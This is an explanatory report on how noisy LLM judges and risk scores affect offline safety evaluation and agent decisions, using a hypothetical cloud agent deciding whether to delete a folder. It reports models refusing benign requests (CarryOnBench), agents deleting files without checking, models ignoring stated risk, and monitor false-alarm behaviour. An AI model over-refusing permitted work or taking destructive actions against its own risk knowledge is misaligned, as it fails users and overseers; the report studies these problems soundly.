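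These comparisons show that the score moved, but not whether it should have. In the example, the messages contained no evidence, so any real movement is drift. When the messages do contain evidence, the tester can use the martingale test on a realistic mix of conversations. Another way to avoid the false sign of overreaction is to use repeated runs, taking the current score from one run and calculating the change from two others. The noise in the current score is then unrelated to the noise in the change, so a rational scorer's expected slope is zero again.

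## What does the instability do to offline evaluation?

Offline evaluation tests a system on stored scenarios or logged conversations instead of live users. Before releasing a new version of the cloud agent, its developers might replay 500 stored requests, have an LLM judge grade each reply as safe or unsafe, and compare the unsafe rate with the old version's. Averages from such tests often change little between runs, even when many individual verdicts change. The instability matters more when developers rely on single verdicts, measure rare harms, or use old logs to predict how a new policy would have performed.

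### Scenarios, replies and grades

Three things can change when someone repeats a test like this: the choice of scenarios, the agent's replies, and the judge's grades for those replies. If the test has *n* scenarios, *m* replies per scenario and *r* gradings per reply, the average grade has a variance of

*S*/*n* + *G*/(*nm*) + *J*/(*nmr*)

where *S* is the variance between scenarios, *G* the variance between replies to the same scenario, and *J* the variance between gradings of the same reply. Suppose a judge grades the cloud agent's replies from 0 to 1, and the three standard deviations are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

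| Design | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one reply each, graded once | 0.037 |
| 100 scenarios, one reply each, graded ten times | 0.036 |
| 100 scenarios, ten replies each, graded once | 0.031 |
| 1,000 scenarios, one reply each, graded once | 0.012 |

Grading each reply ten times barely helps here because grading was the smallest source of variance. Adding scenarios helps most because each one also comes with a new reply and a new grade. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using all the available scenarios before adding runs. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 tasks.

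In Yagubyan's data, noise between repeated gradings made up 44.7% of the variance in single scores, far more than in the example above.

Rerunning a fixed set of scenarios can't reveal the first term, the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scenarios. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used simulation to separate it from judge noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged ten models on the same 500 prompts ten times, and the resulting ranking had nine neighbouring pairs. Resampling the prompts with the judge's verdicts held fixed left the order of six pairs uncertain. Resampling only the judge's runs left three uncertain, and resampling both left six. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would therefore have left the order of most neighbouring pairs uncertain.

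Judges can also differ from one another by a constant amount, which adding scenarios won't average out. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used five models to judge simulated ten-turn therapy sessions, scoring empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.51 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 3.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the paper's estimates for GPT-5.2, in a test with 50 sessions and one randomly chosen judge, the choice of judge contributes a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.07 from all other random sources combined.

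Four of the five judges still ranked the models in the same order. An offset like this matters little when developers compare two versions with the same judge, but it can change the result when they use a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 3.5, GPT-5.2 would fail with Claude as the judge and pass with any of the other four.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for the choice of model, temperature and scoring method. A tester who uses only one of each can't reduce the effect of those choices by collecting more data, and should report how much the result changes under other choices.

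### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

Yorke's main experiment, from October 2026, used 500 coding and mathematics prompts, each with two fixed answers, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the two verdicts were combined into a win for one model or a tie. Three runs with the same setup gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of the outcomes changed from one run to another.

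The total stayed about the same because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If the direction of each change were random, one model would typically gain about √105, or 10, more changes than the other, which is 2% of the prompts. Most of the changes were between a win and a tie, so each was worth half a win or less. A surplus of 10 therefore moves the score by about one point.

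Most of the unstable outcomes were near-ties. Yorke used the third run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, then counted the changes between the other two runs. Outcomes changed on 43.4% of prompts where the third run was an exact tie, but on about 5% of prompts where the preference was strongest. A win for one model became a win for the other on 2.0% of prompts.

Even a total score that is steady across runs can be too noisy for ranking models. The three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models, where several of its neighbours were within about two points of it.

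Yorke also tried set-ups in which the judge gave only a verdict, without reasoning first.

| Set-up | Average score | Outcomes changed by an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.45 | 21.2% |
| Accuracy given priority | 52.96 | 19.3% |
| Verdict only | 49.36 | 5.6% |
| Accuracy given priority, verdict only | 49.48 | 2.0% |

Across the four set-ups that asked only for a verdict, between 2.0% and 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But dropping the reasoning from the default set-up also lowered the score by about four points and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Part of the added repeatability may have come from the judge calling more ties. Yorke had almost no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so the experiment can't show which set-up was more accurate. The verdict-only version also dropped the default instructions for the judge to write its own answer and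 check for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

#### How much of this applies to risk?

The 21.2% is a poor guide to how often risk flags change. Yorke's judge compared the quality of answers rather than rating danger, and Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores, which produces many close comparisons. Each outcome also combined two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, and a tie in one order plus a slight preference in the other counted as a win. Counting those cases as ties lowers the figure to 19.3%.

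Ayyagari tested a wider range of models with one verdict per comparison and found that a smaller share of verdicts changed between identical runs, from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge and the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least. No rerun changed whether a model won or lost overall against the fixed baseline, but on one benchmark, the set of models that Sonnet 4.5 ranked in the top three differed in at least half of the comparisons between runs.

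The pattern should carry over to risk judgements better than the percentages do, because those judgements also flip mostly near a threshold. It is less certain that the changes will cancel out, since that requires similar numbers in both directions.

Changes to a judge's instructions affect the results of safety tests. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify replies from six models to 400 harmful requests, using 12 versions of the judging prompt. The measured rate of harmful replies moved by up to 24.2 percentage points, and by up to 20.1 points among versions that differed only in surface wording. The effect was largest for copyright, at 39.6 points, and absent for harassment. Larsen also found refusals least stable on copyright. Yorke points out that Zhang did not rerun the prompts unchanged to measure noise,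 but noise alone is unlikely to move an average over 400 requests by 20 points.

### Regrading and regenerating

To check a safety result, a developer can have the judge regrade the stored replies or have the agent produce new ones. Regrading takes less computation but tests only the judge. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did both in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* and got very different results.

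Researchers compared a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with three retrained versions, called ES, ESPG and GRPO after their training methods. Each model answered 200 harmful requests with greedy decoding, and Claude Opus 4.8 marked the replies as safe or unsafe. When Opus graded one set of stored replies five times, all five grades agreed in 98.67% of cases. But when the researchers generated the replies again with the same recorded settings, the models' safety ranking changed.

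| Model | Unsafe, first generation | Unsafe, second generation | Unsafe, eight sampled replies per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 7.0% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| ES | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| ESPG | 5.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| GRPO | 10.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |

GRPO ranked third safest of the four in the first generation and safest in the second. Someone who regraded only the second set would have found near-perfect agreement that GRPO was the safest. At most one reply in 100 was identical in the two generations, even at temperature 0, for the reasons given earlier.

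The researchers therefore based their main result on eight replies per request. ESPG's unsafe rate was 5.5 points below the released model's, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6. GRPO's was 0.2 points below, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The rates in the last column are not directly comparable with the others because they come from sampling instead of greedy decoding.

Opus's grades can be consistent and still be wrong. In a separate comparison where models graded the same replies, Claude Haiku marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and an Opus model 11%.

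*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides another example of a judge that scores consistently. The benchmark tests whether models notice danger that only becomes clear over a three-turn conversation about a picture. In one example, a user asks what a person near a cliff edge is doing, then who is standing closest to the edge, and finally which part of the rock might give way under weight. A matching safe conversation ends with a question about equipment for hikers. GPT-5-mini grades each model's replies from 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues report that these scores are stable and agree with human judgements. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable, but a tester would need to generate new replies to find out whether a model would notice the same danger on a second attempt.

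#### Repeated runs of agents

Tests with no LLM judge show how much variation comes from the agent. SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real software problems and checks their solutions with automated tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran it ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread. Developers often present 2- or 3-point improvements from a single run as progress, but many of these could be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs.

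The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences led to different solutions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found the same kind of divergence in office work. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend two measures that show how much an agent's results vary between runs. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *m* runs, the estimate of pass^*k* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *m*. An agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten has a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%. One coding agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt and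 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For safety, pass^*k* is usually more relevant, because an agent that avoids a dangerous deletion in four runs out of five still deletes the folder in the other run.

Mustahsan and colleagues gave agents research questions from the GAIA benchmark, 64 times each, and summarised their consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC). On the hardest level, with web search, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.30 and GPT-5 had 0.63, which they interpret as GPT-5 being more consistent. But their figures imply that GPT-5's results varied more across attempts at the same question, with a within-question variance of about 0.09, compared with about 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed almost every question almost every time, so its scores hardly differed between questions, and that lowered its ICC.

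### Rare risks

In Yorke's experiment, errors in the two directions nearly cancelled because each model won often. Most safety problems are much rarer. Suppose 2% of the conversations in a log involve a real risk, and a judge catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 10,000 conversations, it will produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
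|---|---|---|
| 200 risky conversations | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 harmless conversations | 294 | 9,506 |

The judge flags 474 conversations, or 4.7%, which is more than double the true rate, and 62% of its flags are false. Judging a million conversations would give the same 4.7% with a narrower margin of error. A second run would also flag about 4.7%, so comparing the two totals would not reveal the error.

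Noise can cause this without any bias. If random noise reversed 3% of an otherwise perfect judge's verdicts, the judge would wrongly flag 294 harmless conversations and miss only 6 risky ones, because there are so many more harmless conversations. With the noise in the running example, a request whose risk score averages 0.41 will still reach 0.60 on about 3% of runs.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation. If θ is the true rate, *p* the flagged rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, then

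*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judged results:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87, or 2.0%, which is correct. However, the tester has to know the specificity very precisely. If they believed it was 96%, the estimate would be 0.9%, and at 95% it would be negative. Checking 500 harmless conversations by hand would measure the specificity only to within about 1.5 points, so the corrected rate could be from roughly 0.3% to 3.7%.

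A specificity of 97% is also optimistic for many current judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations with AI companions. The best wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%, GPT-5.4 flagged 26%, and the worst flagged 90%. With GPT-5.4's false-positive rate, the judge in the example would flag 27% of all conversations to find the 2% that mattered.

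*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can create false differences between models. Suppose two agents both have a true risk rate of 2%, but the second writes in a more alarming style, so the judge's specificity is 97% for the first agent and 96% for the second. If the tester measures specificity only on the first agent and uses it for both, the corrected rates will be 2.0% and 3.1%. This error is larger for weaker judges because the correction's denominator is smaller.

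Checking only the flagged cases can't show how many risks the judge missed, a limit that *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) acknowledges. Its four methods for detecting psychological risk factors flagged between 14.9% and 37.8% of chatbot replies, and human checks of the flagged replies could not establish which rate was most accurate.

A random sample that includes unflagged cases can put an upper bound on the failure rate. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 real mental-health conversations, without seeing the automated results. The paper reports an upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate, a rule that applies when reviewers find no failures in the sample. If the true rate were 3/*n*, a sample of *n* conversations would have about a 5% chance of containing no failures. For 600 conversations the bound is 0.5%, so up to about 100 failures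 among the 20,000 would be compatible with a review that found none.

### What logged conversations leave out

Developers often want to test a new conversation policy, the rule that maps the current state of a conversation to an action such as answering, asking, refusing or handing over to a person. A log records only what followed the action the old policy took. If the agent handed the folder request to a human administrator, developers can't tell from the log whether the deletion would have caused a loss.

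Off-policy evaluation tries to fill this gap by reweighting the log. Conversations in which the old policy happened to do what the new policy would often do count for more, and the others count for less. The basic estimate, known as inverse propensity weighting, is

value of new policy ≈ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = π_new(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_old(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the state of conversation *i*, *a*ᵢ the action taken, *r*ᵢ a measure of how well things turned out, and each π the probability that a policy takes that action in that state.

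Suppose the cloud agent escalates to an administrator when its risk score is at least 0.60. Under the old policy, it escalates the folder request with probability 0.31, as given earlier. The new policy averages five independent scores first, which reduces the noise and lowers the probability to 0.13. An escalated conversation therefore gets a weight of 0.13/0.31, or 0.42, and one the agent handled alone gets a weight of 0.87/0.69, or 1.26. In 1,000 such conversations, the 310 escalations count as 130 and the other 690 count as 870, which is the mix the new policy would have produced.

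If 90% of the escalated conversations and 80% of the others went well, the old policy's success rate was 83.1%, and the new policy's estimated rate is 81.3%. The operator can decide whether 180 fewer interruptions are worth that small loss.

#### The missing probabilities

The calculation depends on the 0.31, but a log would normally record only one score, such as 0.62, and the decision to escalate. An analyst who read the rule literally would conclude that a score of 0.62 always leads to escalation and enter 1 as the old probability instead of 0.31. If the analyst made the same mistake for the conversations that weren't escalated, the weights would be 0.13 for escalated conversations and 0.87 for the rest, instead of 0.42 and 1.26. The 1,000 conversations would then count as only 640, and escalations would make up 6% of them instead of 13%. Correct weights average about 1, so a total this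 far from 1,000 is a warning sign.

Noise in the scores helps offline evaluation, provided someone has measured it, because it leads the agent to treat near-identical requests differently by chance. If the old agent had treated all such requests the same way, the log would contain no evidence about the alternative, and no reweighting could supply it. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to randomise on purpose. In one of its examples, 1,000 observations from a well-chosen random policy were as informative as 100,000 from a policy that chose every action with equal probability.

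The developers can estimate the probability by rerunning the old scorer on each logged conversation, if the old model version still exists. With a hundred runs, their estimate of the 0.31 would be accurate to within about 0.09 either way, so the weight for an escalation could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.59.

When rerunning is impossible, analysts have to reconstruct the probabilities. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that the policy behind a conversation log is often unknown. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) trained classifiers to predict a real health-coaching agent's choices from features of the turn and the user, and used the predictions as the old probabilities. This works only if the features include whatever influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome. If the old scorer reacted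 to a detail missing from those features, such as a user's mention of a nightly job, the weights will be wrong for the conversations where that detail mattered.

#### Why long conversations are harder

In a conversation with several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for each turn. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with the probabilities above. The old policy never escalates in 2.4% of such conversations, and the new policy never escalates in 25%. In a log of 1,000 conversations under the old policy, about 24 would therefore have no escalation. Each would get a weight of about 10, and together they would represent a quarter of the new policy's conversations.

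The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted conversations. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 1,000 conversations are worth about 870 for one decision, about 240 for ten, and about 60 for twenty. Errors in the estimated probabilities also multiply across decisions.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes how researchers limit the problem by weighting single responses or turns instead of whole conversations. The health-coaching study did this and also capped every weight at 50. Its results are presented only as estimates of the value of individual turns, not the long-run value of a policy. This limitation matters for a risk-scoring agent because a decision not to escalate may cause harm many turns later.

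*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the ratios by training a second model to simulate how conversations would unfold under the new policy. This method doesn't need the old probabilities, but its results are accurate only if the simulator is, and the simulator has little data on situations that the old policy never reached.

### What a sound evaluation reports

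At a minimum, evaluators need to repeat the test unchanged. Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternative judge set-ups in advance, repeating each one, and reporting both the change in the total and the share of individual outcomes that changed. Each set-up needs its own repeat because the rates of changed outcomes in that study ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%. For an agent, a full repeat includes generating new replies as well as grading them.

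Agreement on individual items matters most when developers use the verdicts one at a time, for example to pick conversations for human review or to decide whether a bug has returned. Ayyagari suggests reporting how many items ever receive different verdicts and how evenly the runs split on those items. Gemini's verdicts changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons in one benchmark, and on those, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Reporting only the overall disagreement rate of 4.9% would hide that the verdicts were close to random on some items and never changed on most.

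The margin of error should cover both the choice of scenarios and the variation between runs. One way to calculate it is to draw scenarios at random from the test, with replacement, pick one stored run for each, and compute the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the margin of error. If the published result comes from a single run, each draw should use a single run too. Ayyagari at first averaged all ten runs in each draw and so understated the judge's noise. To compare two agents, the tester should draw the same scenarios for both, because scenarios that are hard for one are usually hard for the other.

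Evaluators often count every run as a separate scenario, which can make the confidence interval far too narrow. In a study by Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the hardest GAIA questions correctly, with 64 attempts at each of 26 questions. Counting these attempts as 1,664 independent results gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points either way. But there were only 26 questions, and the researchers report a margin of about 16 points.

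## What happens when an agent acts on an unstable judgement?

A threshold can turn a small difference in score into a different action. The cloud agent deletes the folder at a score of 0.59 and stops to ask at 0.61. Its scores for that request average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which puts many of them on each side of the threshold.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, found a similar amount of noise when they repeatedly asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout how likely a patient was to have a given condition. The standard deviation of the answers about each patient averaged just under 0.10.

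### How often the score crosses the threshold

As noted earlier, the score reaches 0.60 on about 31% of checks, so the agent asks for confirmation on those and proceeds on the other 69%. With normally distributed noise, the calculation is

1 − Φ((0.60 − 0.55) / 0.10) = 1 − Φ(0.5) = 0.31

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. Two users with identical conversations therefore get different treatment 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69).

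Suppose the agent deletes the folder in ten batches, one per turn, and scores the risk again before each. No new evidence arrives, so the average stays at 0.55. If the noise is independent at each turn, the chance that at least one score crosses the threshold is 1 − 0.6915¹⁰, or about 97%. If the same error persists across turns, for example because the model misread the folder's name at the start, the chance stays at 31%, and the agent asks either before every batch or not at all.

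Both kinds of noise cause an average of about three questions per conversation. Independent noise spreads them over nearly all users, while with a persistent error 31% of users get all ten questions. Real noise is probably a mixture of the two, since the model's earlier replies stay in the conversation.

| Noise in the score | Crossing on one check | At least one crossing in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.10, independent | 31% | 97% |
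| Standard deviation 0.10, half of the variance persistent | 31% | 76% |
| Standard deviation 0.10, fully persistent | 31% | 31% |
| Standard deviation 0.03, independent | 5% | 39% |

The same arithmetic applies to missed dangers. Suppose the score averages 0.65, so the agent ought to ask. The score will still fall below 0.60 on 31% of checks, and the agent will proceed without asking. If the noise is independent and the user keeps repeating the request, the deletion will go ahead within ten attempts about 97% of the time, and it will take 3.2 attempts on average. If the error instead persists across attempts, the probability of deletion stays at 31% however often the user tries.

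If an agent needs two low risk scores in a row before it may delete anything, independent noise is less harmful than a persistent error. Both checks fail 10% of the time when the noise is independent, compared with 31% when the error persists.

Some monitors have the same problem with repeated checks. The one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises an alarm the first time its signal crosses a fixed threshold, so the chance of a false alarm grows with every step. To keep the chance of any false alarm in ten independent checks to 5%, the cloud agent would need a threshold of about 0.81 for a request that averages 0.55. But a request that averages 0.65 would then trigger a question in only 45% of ten-turn conversations. *E-valuator* (2025) addresses false alarms with sequential hypothesis testing, a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks of the same run.

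### Where should the threshold be?

The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, here an unnecessary question, and *M* the extra cost of a miss, here deleting the folder when the agent should have asked. If the probability of serious loss is *p*, proceeding has an expected cost of *pM* and asking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Asking is at least as good when

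*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This is the earlier *c*/*L* rule with *F* = *c* and *M* = *L* − *c*. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense only if a needless question is 1.5 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless question, the threshold should be 0.05.

Developers often choose thresholds in other ways. *FlexGuard* (2026), a content-moderation system, gives risk scores from 0 to 100 and suggests cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. By that standard, the cloud agent's policy is loose. *FlexGuard* can also pick the cut-off that gives the best F1 score on labelled examples. F1 counts false alarms and misses equally, which makes it a poor choice when one does far more harm than the other.

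*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that the threshold should depend mainly on whether the action is reversible. If the company can restore the folder from a backup, a missed risk does little harm, so the agent can tolerate a higher risk score. Too much caution is also a problem, because the agent will constantly stop to ask the user.

#### When variation is harmless

Noise changes decisions most often near the threshold, but the two options are also closest in value there. If the agent takes the worse option, its expected loss is

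(*F* + *M*) × |*p* − *t*|

where *t* is the correct threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the same relation for models that choose whether to answer a question. Exactly at the threshold, the agent could toss a coin without losing anything.

The expected loss from noise is this loss multiplied by the chance that a score crosses the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it peaks when the average score is about 0.075 from the threshold. The folder request is close to that peak, but its expected loss is still small. If a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 1.5, one unnecessary question has an expected loss of 0.125, and the average over all runs is 0.04. Some of the flips in earlier sections may therefore matter very little.

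However, this assumes that the average score is right. If the true probability of loss is 0.80, deleting the folder is worse than asking by 0.50 in expectation. The noise then helps, because it makes the agent ask on 31% of runs instead of never.

It also assumes that the operator has set the threshold correctly. If the threshold should be 0.05, proceeding at a probability of 0.55 has an expected cost equal to ten needless questions, so proceeding is much worse than asking. The formula leaves out the unfairness of treating identical users differently and the possibility that a user will retry until they get a low score.

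### How noise changes a conversation

If the noise is independent from turn to turn, the cloud agent will switch between proceeding and asking almost four times in ten turns. A chatbot with the same noise would alternate between helping and refusing, so users would be confused and would learn to repeat their requests.

Noise can also delay escalation. If the first check misses a danger, the system may already have caused harm by the time a later check triggers a handover of the conversation to a person.

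A policy with several levels of response can magnify the effect. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends first asking about the user's intent, then adding obstacles such as extra confirmations, then switching to a more conservative model, and finally ending the session if the risk persists. Suppose a crude version moved up one level each time a single noisy score crossed the threshold. A user whose score averaged 0.55 would have their session ended within ten turns 37% of the time, even though that average is too low to justify even the first step. The paper's framework accumulates signals over the conversation, which should make this less likely.

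#### Does the first reply determine the rest?

An agent's action changes the conversation that its later judgements depend on. A user may explain why a folder is safe to delete if the agent asks a question, but may argue or leave if it refuses. Larsen found that refusals can change with the random seed, so two users who make the same request can end up in different conversations by chance alone.

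Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied what happens after a conversation starts badly. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. Each request had a checklist, averaging 18 items, of harmless information the user needed, and the researchers measured how much of it the model provided.

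First replies covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. When users clarified their purpose, total coverage rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. Each clarifying message added about 10 percentage points, regardless of how much the first reply had covered, so a user who gets an unlucky refusal may still get help by clarifying.

The first reply still strongly predicted the total. Part of this link is automatic because the total includes the first reply. Part may also arise because some requests are easier to help with than others. A better test would generate several first replies to the same request and continue each one with the same user messages.

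Recovery also depended on how the user reacted. When a message objected to a refusal without adding information, the reply covered 7.1 points less of the checklist than the model's average, with no gain in safety. A frustrated user may therefore do worse than a patient one after the same random refusal.

Initial refusals gave no lasting safety benefit either. When users clarified their purpose, the most harmful reply in a conversation averaged 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, regardless of how the model had first responded. The share of conversations with a clearly harmful reply rose by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.2 for GPT-5.4 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increase was inevitable because one reply was compared with the worst of about four, but that wouldn't explain why the increase varied so much between models.

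### Two thresholds instead of one

A simple way to reduce switching is to use one threshold for entering a cautious state and a lower one for leaving it, which engineers call hysteresis. *HALMES* (2026) uses this method to decide when to start and stop correcting a model that describes images, so that small changes in its score don't keep turning the correction on and off.

The table shows the long-run effect on the cloud agent when its score averages 0.55 and the noise is independent. In the cautious state, the agent asks for confirmation at every turn.

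| Enter caution at | Leave caution below | Chance of a switch between turns | Share of turns in caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 43% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 31% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 11% | 82% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 11% | 18% |

Lowering the exit threshold to 0.40 removes most of the switching, but the agent then asks for confirmation on 82% of turns when it should proceed. Raising the entry threshold to 0.70 avoids that, but slows the agent's reaction to real danger. If the score averages 0.65, the agent takes an average of 3.2 turns to become cautious, compared with 1.4 under a single threshold of 0.60. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which proposes a similar rule for reversing decisions, also warns that designers must calibrate it on both sides.

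Hysteresis can also make the agent slow to respond to good news. In the earlier example, the nightly job raised the correct score to 0.79 and the backup then lowered it to 0.48. With an exit threshold of 0.40, an agent that had become cautious would remain cautious 79% of the time after learning of the backup. Using two thresholds also doesn't reduce the noise in the score, whereas filtering the score over turns does.

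### Do models act on the risks they state?

The calculations above assume that ordinary software applies the threshold. When one model both judges the risk and chooses the action, its choice may not follow its judgement.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. The prompt gave the points for right and wrong answers, and refusing always scored zero. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, a model should answer only if it is at least 89% confident.

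In the most extreme version, models scored zero for a right answer and lost a point for a wrong one, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only 6% of the time, GPT-4o 7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. The same models refused 93% to 99% of the time in a guessing game where they chose whether to open one of four boxes, with the same scoring.

The models could apparently calculate expected values but rarely did so while also working on a science question. The revised version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports that they did the calculation in 4 of 100 sampled answers to questions, compared with 95 of 100 in the box game.

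Splitting the task into three separate calls helped. The model answered the question in the first, stated its confidence in the second, and decided whether to submit the answer in the third. With a penalty of 8 points on the science questions, this raised the average score of six models from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in one prompt raised it only to −3.43. Refusing every question would have scored 0, which is better than any of these averages.

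#### Newer models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right.

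Results improved when ordinary code applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5 nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost exactly 0. A model can get 0 by never answering, so the code mainly prevented losses. The code also makes the decision depend directly on the stated confidence, so any noise in that number will affect the action.

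The most capable models may act more consistently with their stated probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds, and reports that such mismatches are much less common in the strongest models.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then later chose whether to give the answer to a user or withdraw it. Their ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

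This is compatible with the results on penalties, because a model can withdraw the answers it is least confident in without becoming more selective when errors are penalised more heavily. But Kumaran's result raises another concern for risk scoring, because a low score might partly reflect the model's readiness to go ahead rather than evidence that the action is safe.

#### Can a stated probability explain the action?

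Yamin and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require knowing how a model weighs different outcomes. In separate conversations, they asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition, then once that probability is known, learning the true diagnosis shouldn't help predict the model's decision.

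Adding the true diagnosis improved predictions of the decision in all 16 combinations of model and data set. The improvement was often small, and below 1% in some cases, but it reached 23% in the worst.

Noise alone could produce some of this effect. Suppose a model's decisions perfectly follow its average judgement, but each probability it states is a noisy estimate of that average. The true diagnosis would then help correct the estimate, and so help predict the decision, even though the model's beliefs and actions agreed.

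A second test checked whether models became more likely to diagnose the condition rather than rule it out as their stated probability rose, as they should. Only one of the 16 combinations significantly violated this pattern. Eight had violations in comparisons that involved deferring, though GPT-5 with high reasoning had none. Deferring is equivalent to the cloud agent asking the user, so violations were most common in the choice that matters most for this kind of control.

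#### Knowing about a danger and acting anyway

Agents can also recognise a danger in general terms and still take the dangerous action. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models three versions of each of 328 situations. In one situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and an agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

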